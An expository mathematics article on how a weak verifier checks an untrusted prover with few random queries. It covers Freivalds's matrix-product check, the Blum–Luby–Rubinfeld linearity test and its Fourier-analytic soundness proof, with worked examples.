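# How a verifier checks an untrusted prover with few queries: linearity tests, random self-correction and interactive proofs

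## Checking answers that are costly to compute

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a party with little computing power can check answers from a party with much more. The weaker party cannot repeat the computation, but it can ask a few randomly chosen questions and check whether the answers agree with one another as correct answers must. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld developed this method for numerical programs. Related methods allow a reader to check a written proof by looking at a few places in it, and allow a powerful machine to convince a weak one of a claim through conversation. Some researchers now draw on these results in proposals to oversee AI systems whose work people cannot check directly.

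Suppose someone supplies an extremely fast program P for a function f, and a user can run P on any input but cannot look inside it. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld open *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (conference version 1990, journal version 1993) by asking, "Should we trust that P works correctly?" They give the user two tools. One estimates how often P errs on a random input, and the other computes f correctly at any input, as long as P is not too faulty on average.

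Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains the limits of the two existing ways to gain confidence in a program, formal proof and ordinary testing. A proof of correctness is nearly always far more complex than the program, and it covers neither the compiler nor faulty hardware. Testing is limited by the size of the input range, which may be infinite. It also needs correct values to compare against, and if these come from a second program, both programmers may have made the same mistake. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld therefore set two conditions on a tester. Apart from its calls to P, it must run faster than any correct program for f, which ensures that it isn't just another program for f. Its total time, including the calls, must stay within a constant factor of P's own running time. Such a tester depends only on f, so it will also work for any faster program written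 later.

### The parties and their errors

The **prover** is a powerful, untrusted party that supplies answers. The **verifier** is a trusted party that does little computation, may use randomness, and decides whether to accept the answers. In *Lecture 10* (Kolli and Anand, 2026), notes on a lecture at MIT by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, the prover is a company that trains a model and the verifier is the client who receives it.

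An **oracle** is more limited than a prover. *Black Boxes, Incorporated* (2012) describes it as a box that encodes a function f, so that a computation can send in x and get back f(x) without seeing how the box works. Each request is a **query**. The function is fixed, so the same query always gets the same answer, whereas a prover may adapt its answers to the verifier's earlier questions. Most of the results below measure efficiency by the number of queries.

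A verifier can check some claims without using randomness. A prover who claims that 8,633 has two smaller factors can send 89 and 97, which the verifier checks with one multiplication, even though finding them takes a search. Few answers come with a certificate this convenient, and for the rest a verifier usually has to accept some chance of error, which is described by two numbers.

- **Completeness** is the probability that the verifier accepts when the claim is true and the prover honest.
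- **Soundness error** is the largest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does.

In *A Crash Course on Fast Interactive Proofs*, Thaler requires soundness to hold even against a prover that has unlimited computing power and is trying to deceive the verifier. A rejection establishes less than an acceptance. Kolli and Anand point out that a rejected claim may still be true, because a true claim can come with a bad argument.

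Repeating a check reduces the error exponentially, while the work grows only in proportion to the number of runs. If a check has completeness 1 and soundness error 1/2, the verifier can run it k times with fresh coin tosses and accept only if every run accepts. A true claim still always passes, and a false one passes with probability at most 1/2^k, which is 1 in 1,024 after ten runs and about 1 in a million after twenty.

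If true claims sometimes fail, the verifier can't require every run to accept, because with completeness 2/3 a true claim would pass all of twenty runs only about three times in ten thousand. The verifier instead follows the majority. The error then falls more slowly at first. When each run errs with probability 1/3, the majority of three runs errs 26% of the time and the majority of eleven 12%, but with 251 runs the error is below one in a million.

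### Arithmetic in a finite field

Most of these checks work over a finite field. A field is a set of numbers in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero) obey the usual rules and never lead outside the set. The fractions form a field, but the whole numbers do not, since 1 divided by 2 is not whole. Using a finite field also avoids rounding and lets the verifier draw an element at random, with each equally likely.

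The smallest field has two elements, 0 and 1. They add and multiply as usual, except that 1 + 1 = 0. Addition is therefore the XOR operation, and multiplication is AND.

| a | b | a + b | a · b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every prime number p gives a field too: the integers from 0 to p − 1, with each result replaced by its remainder after division by p. Modulo 5, for example, 3 + 4 = 2. The products of the non-zero elements are these:

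| · | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **2** | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| **3** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Division is possible because each row contains a 1. Since 3 · 2 = 1, dividing by 3 means multiplying by 2, so 4/3 = 4 · 2 = 3. Modulo 6, division by 2 fails because 2 · 3 = 0 and no multiple of 2 equals 1.

### Linear functions and distance

A function f is **linear** if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. When the inputs are n-bit strings and addition is bitwise modulo 2, the linear functions are exactly those that add up a fixed subset of the input bits. For n = 2, there are four.

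| Input x₁x₂ | 0 (empty subset) | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Linear functions are rare. They make up 4 of the 16 functions on two bits, 8 of the 256 on three bits, and 1,024 of the 2^1,024 on ten bits.

The **distance** δ of a function from linearity is the fraction of inputs on which it differs from the nearest linear function. The product x₁ · x₂, which equals 1 only at the input 11, is not linear. Comparing it with all four candidates gives its distance:

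| Linear function | Inputs where x₁ · x₂ differs | Fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 1/4 |
| x₁ | 10 | 1/4 |
| x₂ | 01 | 1/4 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 01, 10, 11 | 3/4 |

So δ = 1/4, with a three-way tie for the nearest function.

Two different linear functions over this field disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Their difference is the sum of some non-empty subset of the input bits. If we pick one bit in that subset and pair each input with the input that has this bit flipped, the sum changes within every pair, so the two functions agree at one input and disagree at the other. The same argument, applied to matrices, gives a complete and practical check.

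### Freivalds's check of a matrix product

A verifier has two n × n matrices A and B. A prover sends a matrix C and claims that AB = C. Recomputing the product by the school method takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries, or n³ in total. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster check, which Alexandrova and Lei (2013), in *CSE525*, count among the first published uses of randomness in algorithms. The check has three steps.

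1. The verifier draws a vector r of n entries, each 0 or 1 by the toss of a fair coin.
2. It computes Br, and then A(Br).
3. It computes Cr, and accepts if the two resulting vectors are equal.

The order in step 2 saves work because the verifier never has to multiply two matrices, only a matrix by a vector. If AB = C, the two vectors agree for every r, so completeness is 1.

Suppose C is wrong. Then the matrix D = AB − C has a non-zero entry d, in row i and column j. The check accepts only if every entry of Dr is zero, including entry i. That entry equals d · r_j + s, where s is the sum of the terms from the other coin tosses. Suppose the verifier tosses the coin for r_j last. Then s is already fixed, and entry i is zero only if r_j = −s/d. A fair coin that yields 0 or 1 equals this value with probability at most 1/2, so the check accepts a wrong C with probability at most 1/2.

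A small example over the two-element field illustrates the bound. Let A have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and let B have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their product has rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). Suppose a prover instead sends the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which is wrong only in the lower right entry. The check detects the error when r is 01 or 11, but not when r is 00 or 10, because those vectors multiply the faulty column by zero.

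Matrix entries and random vectors can also come from a larger field. Alexandrova and Lei note that if each entry of r is uniform over a field of d elements, the bound on the error probability falls from 1/2 to 1/d, because a wrong answer still passes only if the last entry takes one particular value. One random vector over a field of more than a million elements gives about the same error bound as twenty vectors of coin tosses.

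Each run takes three matrix-vector products, or about 3n² multiplications. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) gives the same count. For n = 1,000 and a matrix C with a single wrong entry, the options compare as follows.

| Method | Multiplications | Chance that the error survives |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the whole product | 1,000,000,000 | 0 |
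| Recompute half the entries, chosen at random | 500,000,000 | 1/2 |
| Freivalds, one 0/1 vector | 3,000,000 | 1/2 |
| Freivalds, twenty 0/1 vectors | 60,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Freivalds, one vector over a field of more than 1,000,000 elements | 3,000,000 | less than 1 in 1,000,000 |

Faster multiplication algorithms have not closed the gap between computing a matrix product and checking it. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2023) gives the best known bound for multiplication as roughly n^2.372 operations, but the algorithms that reach it are not practical. Freivalds's check needs on the order of n² operations, about as many as reading the matrices.

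This check reduces the verifier's arithmetic but, unlike the query-based checks that come later, not the amount it has to read. It also saves nothing when the task already takes little computation. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on delegating the matrix arithmetic of language models, notes that checking a matrix-vector product Ab this way takes about n² operations, as many as computing Ab directly. A verifier that reuses the same A can still save work by multiplying a secret random vector into A once and storing the result. Each further check then takes about 2n multiplications.

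### Random questions and structured answers

Two features make Freivalds's check work, and the methods in the rest of the subject depend on both. The first is that the prover cannot predict the verifier's question. If the verifier always used the vector of all ones, it would only compare row sums, and a prover could pass every time with a wrong product by raising one entry of a row by 1 and lowering its neighbour by 1. Engineers have long used fixed checksums like these, in a scheme due to Huang and Abraham, to catch hardware faults. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* shows that infinitely many fault patterns escape the scheme even for 2 × 2 matrices. The problem is worse for larger matrices, because the number of checksums grows with n while the number of entries grows with n².

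Choosing r at random removes these blind spots only if the prover commits to C before the verifier draws r. A prover that knows in advance that r begins with two ones can take the correct product over the two-element field and flip the first two entries of a row. The two changes cancel in Cr, so the verifier accepts an incorrect C.

The amount of randomness matters much less than its secrecy. Freivalds's check uses n coin tosses, but Bennett and colleagues cite a version by Kimbrel and Sinha that needs only about log₂ n (ten for n = 1,000) plus a constant. Künnemann gives a deterministic check that runs in about n² time if the verifier knows beforehand that at most about n entries can be wrong. That assumption is reasonable for errors from a noisy cable, but not for a dishonest prover. Finding a deterministic check that handles arbitrary errors in about n² time, as fast as Freivalds's, remains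 an open problem.

The other feature is structure. If one value is wrong in a table of N unrelated values, a verifier that looks at q random places sees the wrong value with probability q/N, and it must know the right value to recognise the error. Errors in a matrix product are easier to detect because the maps r ↦ ABr and r ↦ Cr are both linear. If the two maps differ at all, then over the two-element field they differ for at least half of all vectors r, so a random r reveals even one wrong entry among a million with probability at least 1/2.

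This kind of structure also lets a verifier catch errors without knowing any correct values. Warmbrand uses the function that gives the remainder after division by a fixed number R, which is linear if remainders are added modulo R. With R = 7, suppose a program returns 2 for the input 23, 3 for 38 and 4 for 61. Since 23 + 38 = 61, the last answer should be 2 + 3 = 5 if the first two are right, so at least one of the three is wrong. Answers that satisfy the equation can still be wrong, because a program that returns 0 for every input satisfies it for every pair. The tester in Warmbrand's guide therefore also checks that the answer goes up by 1, modulo R, when the input goes up by 1.

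Freivalds's verifier multiplies C by r itself, so the map it examines is guaranteed to be linear. A user who can only query a program P has no such guarantee. Before relying on linearity, for instance to correct P's occasional errors, the user must use a few queries to test whether P's answers are linear, or close to it.

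## The three-query test for linear functions

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proposed a test that uses three queries per run, which later authors call the **BLR test** after their initials. The user treats the program as an oracle for a function f from n-bit strings to single bits, and proceeds as follows.

1. Draw two n-bit strings x and y, independently and uniformly at random.
2. Query f at x, at y and at x + y.
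3. Accept if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), and reject otherwise.

As before, all sums are modulo 2. Each run uses 2n coin tosses and three queries. A linear function satisfies the equation for every pair, so the test has completeness 1. It is harder to determine how often the test rejects a nonlinear function. For functions on bits, it rejects a function at distance δ from the nearest linear function with probability at least δ.

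The guarantee has to depend on the distance, because no test with few queries can recognise exact linearity. Moshkovitz and Minton (2010), in *Linearity Testing*, give the reason in a more general setting. Flipping one entry in a linear function's table makes the function nonlinear, but a verifier can detect the change only if it queries that entry. With 20-bit inputs the table has 1,048,576 entries, and for any verifier that makes 300 queries there is some entry that it reads with probability below 1 in 3,000.

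### Why two queries are not enough

Every linear function is 0 at the all-zero string, since f(0) = f(0) + f(0). Apart from that, as Moshkovitz and Minton note, two queries can never rule out linearity, because any values at two different non-zero inputs fit some linear function. For example, the product x₁ · x₂ from the previous section has the values 0, 0 and 1 at 01, 10 and 11. The values at 01 and 10 fit the zero function, those at 01 and 11 fit x₁, and those at 10 and 11 fit x₂. Only all three values together rule out linearity, because 01 + 10 = 11 but 0 + 0 is not 1.

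A test with completeness 1 must accept whenever the answers match some linear function. A two-query test of this kind would therefore accept every function that is 0 at the all-zero string, no matter how far the function is from linear.

Two queries are still too few if the test may sometimes reject a linear function. Suppose an oracle picks a random subset of the input bits and answers each query with the sum of those bits modulo 2, which is a linear function. Its answers at two different non-zero inputs are independent fair coin tosses. A table filled by coin tosses, with a 0 at the all-zero string, gives two answers with exactly the same distribution, so the verifier cannot distinguish the two cases. Yet for large n, almost every such table differs from every linear function on nearly half of all inputs.

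Three queries at unrelated points fail for the same reason. The third query is useful only if its point is the sum of the other two, because a linear function's value there must equal the sum of its values at the other two points.

### From most pairs to most inputs

If f differs from some linear function on a fraction δ of inputs, the test rejects with probability at most 3δ. Each of the three query points, taken alone, is uniformly random, so it is one of the inputs where they differ with probability δ. The test can reject only if at least one of the three points is such an input, which happens with probability at most 3δ by the union bound.

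The user needs the converse, that if the equation holds for most pairs, then a single linear function must agree with f on most inputs. In *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, O'Donnell and Tan (2012) treat these as two separate notions of approximate linearity and explain why they are not obviously equivalent. If the equation holds for every pair, the converse is easy to prove. Let eᵢ be the string whose only 1 is in position i. Any x is the sum of the eᵢ for the positions where x has a 1, so applying the equation repeatedly gives f(x) as the sum of the corresponding values f(eᵢ). Hence f(x) is the sum of a fixed subset of the input bits, those with f(eᵢ) = 1. But this argument uses the equation at a few particular pairs, and if the equation holds only for most pairs, it may fail at those.

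Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved the converse with a counting argument based on majority votes. The proof below comes from *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two* by Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, who first presented it in 1995 and connected the test with Fourier analysis. *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime* (2025) describes it as an early use of Fourier analysis on bit strings, which is now also used in learning theory, coding theory and voting theory.

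### Correlations with linear functions

The proof begins by replacing each bit f(x) with a sign F(x), which is +1 where f(x) = 0 and −1 where f(x) = 1. Adding bits modulo 2 then becomes multiplying signs. Raskhodnikova, in *Sublinear Algorithms*, calls this the "great notational switch". Because the values of F are real numbers, we can average them.

We write the linear functions in the same way. For each subset S of the n positions, let χ_S(x) be +1 if x has an even number of 1s in the positions of S, and −1 if it has an odd number. Linearity then means that χ_S(x + y) = χ_S(x) · χ_S(y).

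The **Fourier coefficient** c_S is the average of F(x) · χ_S(x) over all inputs x. The product is +1 where the two functions agree and −1 where they differ, so

c_S = 1 − 2 · (fraction of inputs where f differs from the linear function for S).

The coefficient measures correlation. It is 1 if the functions are identical, 0 if they agree on half of all inputs and −1 if they differ everywhere. The linear function nearest to f has the largest coefficient. It differs from f on a fraction δ of inputs, so its coefficient is 1 − 2δ. For the product x₁ · x₂, the fractions in the earlier table give the coefficients 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2.

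The proof needs three facts about these quantities. The first is that the average of χ_S(x) · χ_T(x) is 1 if S = T and 0 otherwise. This restates the earlier observation that two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs.

The second fact is that the coefficients determine F completely:

F(x) = sum over all S of c_S · χ_S(x).

This holds because each function can be written as a list of 2^n real numbers, one for each input. By the first fact, the lists for the different χ_S are perpendicular to one another. There are 2^n of them in a space of 2^n dimensions, so every list, including F, is a weighted sum of them. The weight of χ_T can be found by multiplying both sides by χ_T(x) and averaging over x. Every other term on the right averages to zero, which leaves the weight of χ_T, and the left side is c_T by definition. For the product x₁ · x₂ at the input 11, the sum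 is 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1, which is correct because the product equals 1 there.

The third fact, Parseval's identity, is that the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. Since F(x) is always +1 or −1, the average of F(x)² is 1. If we replace each F in F(x)² by its sum and multiply out, the first fact removes all terms with two different subsets and leaves the sum of the c_S².

### The acceptance probability

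In the new notation the test accepts if F(x) · F(y) = F(x + y), or equivalently if F(x) · F(y) · F(x + y) = 1. When the test rejects, this product is −1. The expression 1/2 + 1/2 · F(x) · F(y) · F(x + y) therefore equals 1 if the test accepts the pair (x, y) and 0 if it rejects, and its average over all pairs is the acceptance probability.

To compute the average of the triple product, replace each of the three factors by its sum, using S for the subsets in the first, T in the second and U in the third. Multiplying out gives one term for every choice of S, T and U:

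c_S · c_T · c_U · average of χ_S(x) · χ_T(y) · χ_U(x + y).

Linearity allows us to split χ_U(x + y) into χ_U(x) · χ_U(y). Since x and y are independent, the average then separates into two factors, the average of χ_S(x) · χ_U(x) and the average of χ_T(y) · χ_U(y). The first is zero unless S = U, and the second is zero unless T = U. Only the terms in which all three subsets coincide survive, and each contributes c_S³. Hence

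acceptance probability = 1/2 + 1/2 · (sum over all S of c_S³).

For a linear function, one coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0, so the formula gives an acceptance probability of 1. A large table of coin tosses has only tiny coefficients. Their squares still add up to 1, but their cubes add up to almost 0, so the acceptance probability is close to 1/2, as expected when the third answer matches the other two only by chance.

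No coefficient exceeds 1 − 2δ, so c_S³ is at most (1 − 2δ) · c_S² for every S. Since the squares sum to 1, the cubes sum to at most 1 − 2δ. The test therefore accepts with probability at most 1/2 + 1/2 · (1 − 2δ) = 1 − δ. This gives the soundness bound: the test rejects with probability at least δ.

### A three-bit example

Take the linear function x₁ + x₂ on three bits and flip its value at the input 100.

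| Input x₁x₂x₃ | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The closest linear function to f is x₁ + x₂, which differs from f on one of the eight inputs, so the distance of f from linearity is 1/8. The short argument for exact linearity gives x₂ instead, because the values of f at 100, 010 and 001 are 0, 1 and 0, but x₂ differs from f on three inputs.

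There are 8 · 8 = 64 pairs (x, y). The test rejects a pair when exactly one of its three query points is 100. Two wrong values cancel, and all three points cannot be 100 because 100 + 100 = 000. If x = 100, a second query point is also 100 exactly when y is 000 or 100, so the test rejects for the other six choices of y. For example, x = 100 and y = 010 give the answers 0 and 1, which sum to 1, but f(110) = 0. By the same reasoning, the test rejects six pairs with y = 100 and six with x + y = 100. It therefore rejects 18 of the 64 pairs, or about 28%.

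The formula must give the same number. These are the coefficients of f:

| Linear function | Inputs where f differs | Coefficient | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 of 8 | 3/4 | 27/64 |
| 0 | 3 of 8 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| x₂ | 3 of 8 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| x₃ | 3 of 8 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| x₂ + x₃ | 3 of 8 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| x₁ | 5 of 8 | −1/4 | −1/64 |
| x₁ + x₃ | 5 of 8 | −1/4 | −1/64 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 5 of 8 | −1/4 | −1/64 |

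Before the flip, each of the other seven linear functions differed from x₁ + x₂ on four inputs. The flip removes one difference for the four functions that are 0 at 100 and adds one for the three that are 1 there. The squares of the Fourier coefficients add up to 9/16 + 7/16 = 1, as Parseval's identity requires. The cubes of the coefficients add up to 28/64, so the test accepts with probability 1/2 + 14/64 = 46/64 and rejects with probability 18/64.

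Any other linear function and any other non-zero input would give the same count. The test catches a flip at 000 slightly more often, rejecting 22 pairs, because it reads the wrong value three times when x = y = 000 and the errors no longer cancel.

The proven minimum for δ = 1/8 is 8 rejected pairs in 64, so the test rejects many more pairs here than it has to. Rare errors are caught more often than this minimum because each run queries three points, any of which could be an error, and two errors in the same run are unlikely.

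### How many runs to make

Since completeness is 1, the user can repeat the test and accept only if every run accepts. If f is at distance δ or more, it passes t runs with probability at most (1 − δ)^t.

Suppose the user wants to reject every function at distance 5% or more with 99% confidence. Then 0.95^t must be at most 0.01. The smallest such t is 90, and 90 runs of three queries each take 270 queries. This number does not depend on n, so it is the same for a table with a thousand entries and for a function on 100 bits, whose table would have about 10^30 entries. Only the number of coin tosses and the length of each query grow with n.

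The same calculation gives the number of runs for other requirements. Each run takes three queries.

| Distance to detect | 90% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 459 | 1,375 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 270 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 132 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 | 49 |

Halving the distance to be detected roughly doubles the number of runs needed, while cutting the error probability by a factor of ten adds only a fixed number of runs. Raskhodnikova's rule of thumb is 2/δ runs for a distance of δ, which is 40 runs for a distance of 5%. A function at that distance then passes all 40 runs at most 13% of the time.

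Proving a stronger bound on the rejection probability lets a user run the test fewer times. According to Bellare and colleagues, the analysis that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld published showed only that the test rejects with probability at least 2δ/9. A user relying on that bound would need 413 runs instead of 90 for the same assurance. Even 90 is more than necessary, since the true rejection probability for small δ is closer to 3δ.

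The recipe protects against bad tables, but it also often rejects slightly faulty ones. A program that errs on 1% of inputs, which the user might be happy to keep, fails at least one of 90 runs with a probability of about 60% or more. A user who can tolerate some errors should count the rejections instead of stopping at the first. Because the test rejects with a probability between δ and 3δ, the rejection rate can be used to estimate the distance δ. If 6% of a very large number of runs reject, then δ lies between about 2% and 6%. To tell a program with 1% errors from one with 5%, the user can make 3,000 runs and reject if more than 4% of them fail. The first program fails at most 3% of runs on average and the second at least 5%, so with 3,000 runs the user misclassifies either program less than 1% of the time.

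This analysis assumes that f is an oracle, with every answer fixed before the verifier picks x and y. A prover that sees x and y first can pass every run by answering the third query with the sum of its first two answers.

### Other fields and groups

The test works unchanged beyond bits and needs only a group, which is a set with an operation that behaves like addition and has a matching subtraction. A function f between groups is called a homomorphism if it satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). One example is the remainder function from the previous section, which maps the group of integers modulo 700 to the group of integers modulo 7. Over a field of p elements, with p prime, the homomorphisms from strings of n field elements to single elements are the sums a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ with fixed coefficients.

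The user again queries f at random points x and y and at their sum. Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing*, proves that this test rejects a function at distance δ from the nearest homomorphism with probability at least δ/2 or 0.1666, whichever is smaller. At a distance of 5%, each run rejects with probability at least 2.5%, so 182 runs give 99% confidence. The number of runs again doesn't depend on the size of the groups. The guaranteed rejection probability stops growing once δ reaches about one third, while for functions on bits it keeps growing until δ reaches 1/2, the largest possible distance in that case.

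### How strong the axioms must be

Logicians have recently examined how much mathematics is needed to prove that the BLR test works. They work in bounded arithmetic, which studies theories whose axioms correspond to efficient computation. The basic theory, due to Stephen Cook, formalises reasoning about polynomial-time algorithms. It is poorly suited to probabilities such as the BLR test's rejection probability, which is an average over 4^n pairs, too many for an efficient algorithm to enumerate.

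For nearly twenty years the usual remedy has been a stronger theory by Emil Jeřábek, called APC₁. It adds the principle that a function from a finite set to a set twice as large must miss at least one element of the larger set. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the BLR test can be analysed without this principle. Its theory, APX₁, adds a symbol for the estimated probability that a circuit outputs 1 on a random input, together with four axioms. Each estimate lies between 0 and 1. The estimate is exact for a circuit that reads no input. Estimates at different levels of precision agree up to their stated errors. The estimate for a circuit is close to the average of the two estimates obtained by fixing one input bit to 0 and to 1.

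From these axioms, Chen and colleagues prove that if the test rejects f with probability at most ε, for ε below 1%, then some linear function differs from f on at most about a 5ε fraction of the inputs. They formalise the older majority-vote argument, which Ján Pich had already carried out in APC₁, rather than the Fourier proof. The Fourier proof improves the bound to ε but uses sums over 2^n coefficients.

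*Approximate Counting and the Provability of Combinatorial Principles* (Korten, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how weak the four axioms are. A scheme that compresses every n-bit string to n − 1 bits and then tries to restore it must get at least half of the strings wrong, because there are only half as many compressed strings as originals. Korten and colleagues prove that when the compression and decompression functions are arbitrary oracles, APX₁ cannot prove that, for every n, at least one string comes back wrong, whereas APC₁ can.

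## What a passed test shows and what it leaves open

No test with few queries can certify exact linearity, because it will almost certainly miss a single wrong output. If a program on 100-bit inputs is wrong on one random input, even a billion queries will include that input with probability below 10^-21.

Devadas and Rubinfeld (2015), in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers*, require a self-tester to pass a program that is right on every input and to fail one that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of inputs, each with probability at least 2/3. The tester may pass or fail a program with fewer errors, so a program that passes may still be wrong on some inputs. Devadas and Rubinfeld distinguish a self-tester from a checker, which tests whether the program's answer on one given input is correct.

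### What a pass supports

Suppose the user makes enough runs to reject any function at distance 5% or more with 99% confidence, and the program passes. Then either the program agrees with some linear function on more than 95% of inputs, or an event with probability at most 1% has occurred. The probability that the program is close to linear also depends on how common bad programs were to begin with, so it can be lower than 99%. If nine in ten of a supplier's programs are at distance 5% or more and the rest are perfect, up to one in twelve of the programs that pass will be bad.

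The user also cannot learn from a pass which linear function the program is close to. Only one linear function is at a distance below 1/4, because two that close to the program would disagree on fewer than half of all inputs, and different linear functions disagree on exactly half. But finding it takes at least n queries, since there are 2^n linear functions and each answer is one bit.

A user who needs a particular function must therefore also check something known about that function. Devadas and Rubinfeld do this for programs that multiply n-bit integers by a fixed number b. A program that multiplies by some other number satisfies every additive equation, so their tester also draws a random x and checks that the answers for x and 2^n − x add up to b · 2^n. It can compute b · 2^n without multiplying by appending n zeros to b in binary. For an error rate of 1/8, their analysis requires 96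 rounds of this check and about 709 of the additive one to catch a bad program with probability 3/4.

### Distance and rejection for functions on bits

So far we know that the BLR test rejects a function on bits with a probability between δ and 3δ. Bellare and colleagues also worked out the relation much more precisely. Let D be the set of inputs where f differs from its nearest linear function, so that a random input lies in D with probability δ. The test rejects if exactly one of its three query points lies in D, or all three, because two errors cancel. Any two of the points are independent, so both lie in D with probability δ². If s is the probability that all three do, then by inclusion and exclusion exactly one does with probability 3δ − 6δ² + 3s. Adding the case of three errors gives

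rejection probability = 3δ − 6δ² + 4s.

For the three-bit example, where δ is 1/8, this gives 18/64 for the flip at 100, where s = 0, and 22/64 for the flip at 000, where s = 1/64. Both values match the earlier counts.

Since s cannot be negative, the test rejects with probability at least 3δ − 6δ². It rejects with exactly this probability if no two members of D add up to a member of D. Bellare and colleagues give the example of the inputs that begin with 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 or 1111. These make up 5/16 of all inputs, and any subset of them has the same property, so the bound cannot be improved for distances up to 5/16. For larger distances, other bounds are stronger.

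| Distance δ | Proven minimum rejection probability |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5/16 | 3δ − 6δ² |
| 5/16 to 45/128 | 45/128, about 35% |
| 45/128 to 1/2 | δ |

The minimum rejection probability reaches 3/8 at δ = 1/4, then falls to 45/128 at δ = 5/16, where the flat stretch begins. Some functions at distance 5/16 are therefore less likely to be rejected than any function at distance 1/4. Every function at distance 1/4 or more is rejected with probability at least 45/128.

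In the last range of δ, the true minimum is slightly higher than δ. Kaufman, Litsyn and Xie proved this with tools from coding theory in *Breaking the ε-Soundness Bound of the Linearity Test over GF(2)*, but the improvement they proved at δ = 0.4 is only about one ten-millionth. Computer-generated examples by Bellare and colleagues suggest that the bound cannot be raised much further.

When the distance δ is small, the sharper bound gives a much tighter estimate of it. If the test rejects 6% of a very large number of runs, the earlier bounds place δ between 2% and 6%, while the sharper one places it between 2% and 2.1%. For distances of 5% or more, the sharper bound also reduces the number of runs needed for 99% confidence from 90 to 32, because it shows that each run rejects with probability at least 13.5%.

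Those 32 runs make 96 queries, which is close to the fewest possible. Arora, Kelman and Meir note in *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024) that any linearity test needs on the order of 1/δ queries. One can see why by taking the zero function on long inputs and changing each entry to 1 with probability 5%. The result almost certainly lies at a distance very close to 5% from the nearest linear function. A verifier that makes q queries sees only zeros with probability 0.95^q, and a test with completeness 1 must accept in that case. Getting this probability below 1% takes at least 90 queries.

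### Coppersmith's example

In other groups, a function can be far from every homomorphism and still pass most runs of the test. Don Coppersmith, one of Bellare's co-authors, found the standard example. It uses the integers modulo m, where m is a multiple of 3 and at least 9, and a function f that rounds each integer to the nearest multiple of 3. The values of f for m = 9 are as follows.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
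|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The homomorphisms from this group to itself are the maps that multiply by a fixed number. The map x ↦ x agrees with f only at 0, 3 and 6, and no other multiplier gives more agreement, so f is at distance 2/3 from the nearest homomorphism.

Each input is a multiple of 3 plus a remainder of −1, 0 or 1, and f drops the remainder. If x has remainder r and y has remainder s, then x + y differs from f(x) + f(y) by r + s. When r + s is −1, 0 or 1, f rounds x + y to f(x) + f(y) and the test accepts. It rejects only if both remainders are 1 or both are −1, which are two of the nine equally likely combinations. For instance, if x = 4 and y = 7, then f(x) + f(y) = 3 + 6 = 0, but x + y = 2 and f(2) = 3.

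The test accepts so often because the multiples of 3 are closed under addition, and rounding errors in opposite directions cancel. On bits, a rejection rate of 2/9 would mean that f differs from some homomorphism on at most about 9% of inputs, but here f differs from every homomorphism on 67% of them.

A user who requires every run to pass will still catch this function with 99% confidence in 19 runs. A user who tolerates some rejections and infers the distance from their rate can be misled. According to Bellare and colleagues, every function at distance 1/4 or more, in any finite group, has a rejection probability of at least 2/9, and the lower bound 3δ − 6δ² on that probability also holds in all groups. A rejection rate just below 2/9 therefore still guarantees a distance of at most about 9%, but a rate of 2/9 no longer does.

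### When the test accepts only slightly more often than chance

For functions on bits, even a modest acceptance rate is informative. The test rejects with probability at least δ, the fraction of inputs on which the function differs from the nearest linear function. A function that the test accepts 60% of the time therefore agrees with some linear function on at least 60% of inputs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

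At this distance, several linear functions may fit equally well. Agreement with a linear function on 60% of inputs corresponds to a Fourier coefficient of 0.2. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so at most 25 of them can be that large. In general, as Kaufman and colleagues note, a function at distance δ from its nearest linear function has at most 1/(1 − 2δ)² linear functions at that distance. The function x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ has ten equally good approximations, each right on 5/8 of inputs. The test accepts it about 53% of the time, and this rate gives no reason to prefer any one of the ten.

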